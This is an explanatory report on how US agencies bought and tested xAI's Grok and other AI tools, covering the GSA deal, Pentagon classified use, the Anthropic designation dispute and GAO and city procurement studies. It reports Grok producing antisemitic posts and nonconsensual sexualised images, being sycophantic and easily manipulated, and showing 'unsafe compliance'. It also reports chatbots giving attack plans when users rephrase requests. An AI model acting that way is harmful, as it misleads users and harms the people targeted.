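GSA was preparing its own deal with xAI that summer. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that a service agreement on a reseller's website contained the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25", so approval was probably close before Grok's antisemitic posts in July. In August GSA announced deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not with xAI. Two sources told *Wired* they believed the agency had dropped xAI because of the posts. GSA did not confirm this, and said a model's absence did not mean it had made a final decision.

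If the sources were right, evidence of a failure delayed a purchase. But Musk and Trump had also fallen out publicly over the president's spending bill, which could equally explain the delay.

The evidence about why Grok came back is better. In late August, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, wrote to staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House). The schedule is GSA's catalogue of products that agencies can order. *Wired* obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quoted it.

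Earlier that month Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, had said the agency still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 before taking them to its safety board. He described the work as measurement and said GSA was not putting Grok into operation, according to FedScoop. The email therefore suggests the White House wanted Grok in the catalogue whether or not the evaluation was complete. It doesn't show that anyone told the testers what to conclude.

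### Forty-two cents

On 25 September 2025 GSA announced that any federal agency could use Grok 4 and a faster version for $0.42 until March 2027. The reseller Carahsoft's guide, *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government Purchase*, gives a list price of $360 per licence per year. The offer covered unlimited users, so an agency with 10,000 staff would pay 42 cents instead of $5.4 million over 18 months. xAI also promised engineers to help agencies set up the software.

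Such an offer makes commercial sense if agencies come to depend on the product. The agreement let agencies upgrade to paid subscriptions with higher usage limits and more features. Staff who have built their routines around a chatbot for 18 months may find it hard to give up when the price rises.

Price does little to explain why an agency would choose Grok over its rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) noted that OpenAI charged agencies $1 a year. Anthropic charged the same, so Grok was only about a dollar cheaper over the full 18 months. Nominal prices mattered more to the decision to try a chatbot at all, because an agency could start without finding money in its budget or defending the expense.

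GSA's announcement gave other reasons, including government efficiency and winning "the global AI race". It quoted Musk's claim that xAI had the most capable models in the world, but did not mention a safety test.

Politics may have helped too. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, read the deal as a sign that Trump and Musk were reconciling. The timing fits both that reading and GSA's version, in which the agency paused, tested the model and then approved it. Gruenbaum's email is the main reason to think politics played a part.

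### Two tests of the same chatbot

FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports GSA's version, as told by an agency official. The official said GSA's safety team had tried to reproduce the problems reported in July, looked for their root cause and tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias. GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

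In October, campaign groups led by Public Citizen wrote to the White House budget office, which issues guidance on federal AI purchases. They asked it to suspend the use of Grok under the deal and said GSA should at least publish its assessment. GSA did not respond to a request for comment, and xAI sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*.

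In January 2026 a GSA team reached a much less favourable conclusion. Its report, quoted by The Wall Street Journal, said that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. According to Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. People who had reviewed the chatbot for the government said it was unusually vulnerable to *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

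Both results could be correct, although they look contradictory. The September testers mainly wanted to know whether Grok 4 would repeat the behaviour seen in July. "Unsafe compliance" is a different fault, in which a model provides something harmful on request, so a model that passes a test for bias could still explain how to make a weapon.

An organisation that installs a chatbot can add its own instructions, and filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The word "unguarded" suggests that the January finding describes Grok without such protection, while the September approval depended on agencies following guidelines. Approval on those terms could be reasonable for an agency with good filters, but not for one that connects its software straight to the model. The results may also differ because xAI changed the model between the tests, or because the two teams set different pass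 marks. GSA has published neither assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

A long record of harmless use would not prove the chatbot safe either. The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, but someone who wants harmful output from a chatbot will keep rephrasing the request until it works, and can then share the wording with others.

GSA was offering Grok to other agencies, but people who spoke to the Journal said it kept the chatbot off USAi, its own platform where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. Managers nevertheless told staff to put xAI's logo on the site. Gruenbaum replied that the agency evaluates all models rigorously and had "followed established procedures" with xAI.

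xAI did not respond to the Journal. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of press reports, gives the company's side. After GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, took concerns to the White House, its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called xAI. The company said that it had a separate platform for government and that safety fixes were under way. If so, Grok's behaviour on X is weaker evidence about the version agencies use. But GSA's January findings came from its own testing, and xAI's answer does not say which of them the fixes would address.

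Grok's rivals have safety problems too. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November 2026 that federal investigators had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An agency that rejected every model with a serious failure could not have bought any of these four. The NSA and GSA findings are useful because they compared Grok with other models, but a buyer would need to know how large the difference was.

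### All lawful uses

On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks (WYSU, 2026). He was speaking at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Days earlier, Grok had caused an international outcry by making sexualised images of real people without their consent. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cites researchers' estimate that it made three million of these images in a few days, some of them showing children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI later limited the image tools to paying customers.

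Inside the Pentagon, the team led by Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, had also sent memos up the chain of command warning about Grok's safety and questioning whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson left in mid-February, partly because safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. In a public farewell, Johnson praised the team and mentioned "impossible situations" but did not give that reason.

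About a week later, xAI signed an agreement covering classified systems, a defence official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Political Wire reported that several agencies had already raised warnings about Grok (*Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, 2026).

Until then, Claude had been the only model available on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

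The best-documented reason for the classified deal is that defence officials wanted a supplier without Anthropic's restrictions, which has little to do with evidence about either model. Grok did not have a clear lead in capability. Gregory Allen, a defence analyst who once worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal, "I do not believe they are peers in performance right now". Defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, but they were prepared to accept that difficulty.

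The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for wanting suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their systems. Elected governments and courts decide what the military may do, and a commander would not want a supplier to refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation. Relying on a single company for classified work was also risky, whatever that company's policies. But an AI system may still be too unreliable for a use that the law permits. Under these terms, the buyer has to judge whether the system is good enough for each use, and the official responsible for raising such doubts had just left.

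xAI's acceptance may not have been strictly necessary. On 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement for human responsibility over the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). That is OpenAI's description of the terms. If it is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits from a supplier.

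Officials did judge Grok effective at one task, imitating an enemy in war games, according to the Journal's sources. A model that readily goes along with hostile requests may be good at playing an opponent and still be a bad office assistant.

In March, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for a copy of the agreement. Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok, as it typically does with purchases, and what it had done about the NSA and GSA findings. Meanwhile, the Energy Department was trying Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Branch, of Public Citizen, reports that the department's inventory listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". This is one of the few claims about missing tests that rest on an official document.

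Grok reached GenAI.mil, the military's main AI platform, on 31 August 2026, more than seven months after Hegseth's speech. An official told Vincent (2026) that the department was "moving at wartime speed" (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon said that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, a security standard for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance is evidence that the system stores data securely, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot gives a wrong or dangerous answer.

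### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply-chain risk and ordering staff to remove its products from national security systems. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA then removed Anthropic from USAi and its own catalogue, saying it rejected "attempts to politicize" national security work.

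Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. In late August a federal judge in California ruled that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. The court found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

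The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted this. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change how it behaves, especially if the supplier has already objected to some of the military's plans.

The same argument applies to other suppliers, including xAI. A change to Grok's instructions seems to have triggered its antisemitic posts in July 2025, which shows how quickly a company can alter a chatbot, even by mistake. A buyer can reduce this risk by controlling when updates take effect and testing each version first. A supplier's willingness to accept all lawful uses is little evidence of whether its next update will work properly.

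### Tools nobody had asked for

The purchase of Grok was unusually political, but federal agencies have bought other AI tools without testing them first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), covers 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, before the Grok deals. The auditors chose the cases for variety, so the results cannot show how common each problem is.

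Some agencies have received AI tools they hadn't asked for. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot that was not in the requirements. This can get new features to staff quickly. But an agency that hasn't planned to buy AI is unlikely to have mentioned it in the contract, and may have no remedy if the tool becomes less reliable.

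Federal guidance from April 2025 encourages but does not require agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract, whereas the English NHS made safety an entry condition for its chest imaging suppliers. American agencies must authorise an AI system before they deploy it, and the rules are stricter for "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, but by then the agency has already chosen a supplier.

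Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed also had trouble deciding how to test AI, and those at the federal standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years to award. An agency that waits that long may end up with an outdated model.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran into this problem when it wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, which limited the terms it could set. Officials found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

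FEMA also had a system that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA extended the contract for another year. Another FEMA office using the same contract would have had to discover the problem for itself.

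Some government buyers did better. The military's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, gave small contracts to several companies and tested their products before making larger commitments. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for spotting suicide risk in survey answers before deploying it, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Both examples show that agencies can act on test results if they get them before the main commitment.

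GAO recommended that the four agencies collect and share lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed. The recommendations would not require testing before a contract is awarded.

### A purchase below the threshold

City governments have fewer specialists and even less bargaining power. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They recruited most of the cities through professional contacts, and large cities were overrepresented.

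Many AI tools never went through a formal purchase because cities let employees buy things below a certain price with a government card, and free or cheap AI services fell under the limit. A procurement director explained that such limits use price to judge a purchase's risk. By that measure, a 42-cent chatbot would be among the safest things a city could buy. Price works tolerably well as a guide for office furniture, but a free transcription service can leak residents' private information just as an expensive one can.

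More expensive tools got more scrutiny, but often at the wrong time. A procurement specialist in one city described a past IT purchase in which ten employees scored the written bids and invited the top three companies to give live demonstrations. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use an AI system behind a paywall. When harms appeared after deployment, employees in several cities regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that couldn't reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

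Vendors' demonstrations considerably influenced what employees thought AI could do and what might go wrong. Vendors often did not volunteer basic information about their systems. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information, and said that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. This resembles the pattern of capability demonstrations coming before safety evidence, although the interviews cannot show whether better information would have changed the purchase.

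Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free tools. One ran it through a purchasing system that every department already used, so staff were fairly confident they would catch new AI products. In cities where departments bought their own software, reviewers might not know a product existed.

### What the auditors will see

The federal government has since moved towards more outside checking. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let the government test their models. Buyers will benefit only if they can learn the results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

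On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

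An outside auditor could check whether a company runs the tests it claims to run, which a hospital or a city cannot do from a sales presentation. But an audit of internal controls examines how a company manages risk, and an agency also needs to know how often a particular version of Grok fails with the filters and instructions the agency will use. Auditors may not measure that failure rate, and the companies' agreement to hire them does not by itself give buyers a right to read the reports.

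Agencies will need the information by mid-March 2027, when the 42-cent offer for Grok ends and those that have come to rely on the model must decide whether to pay more. The standards are due six weeks earlier.
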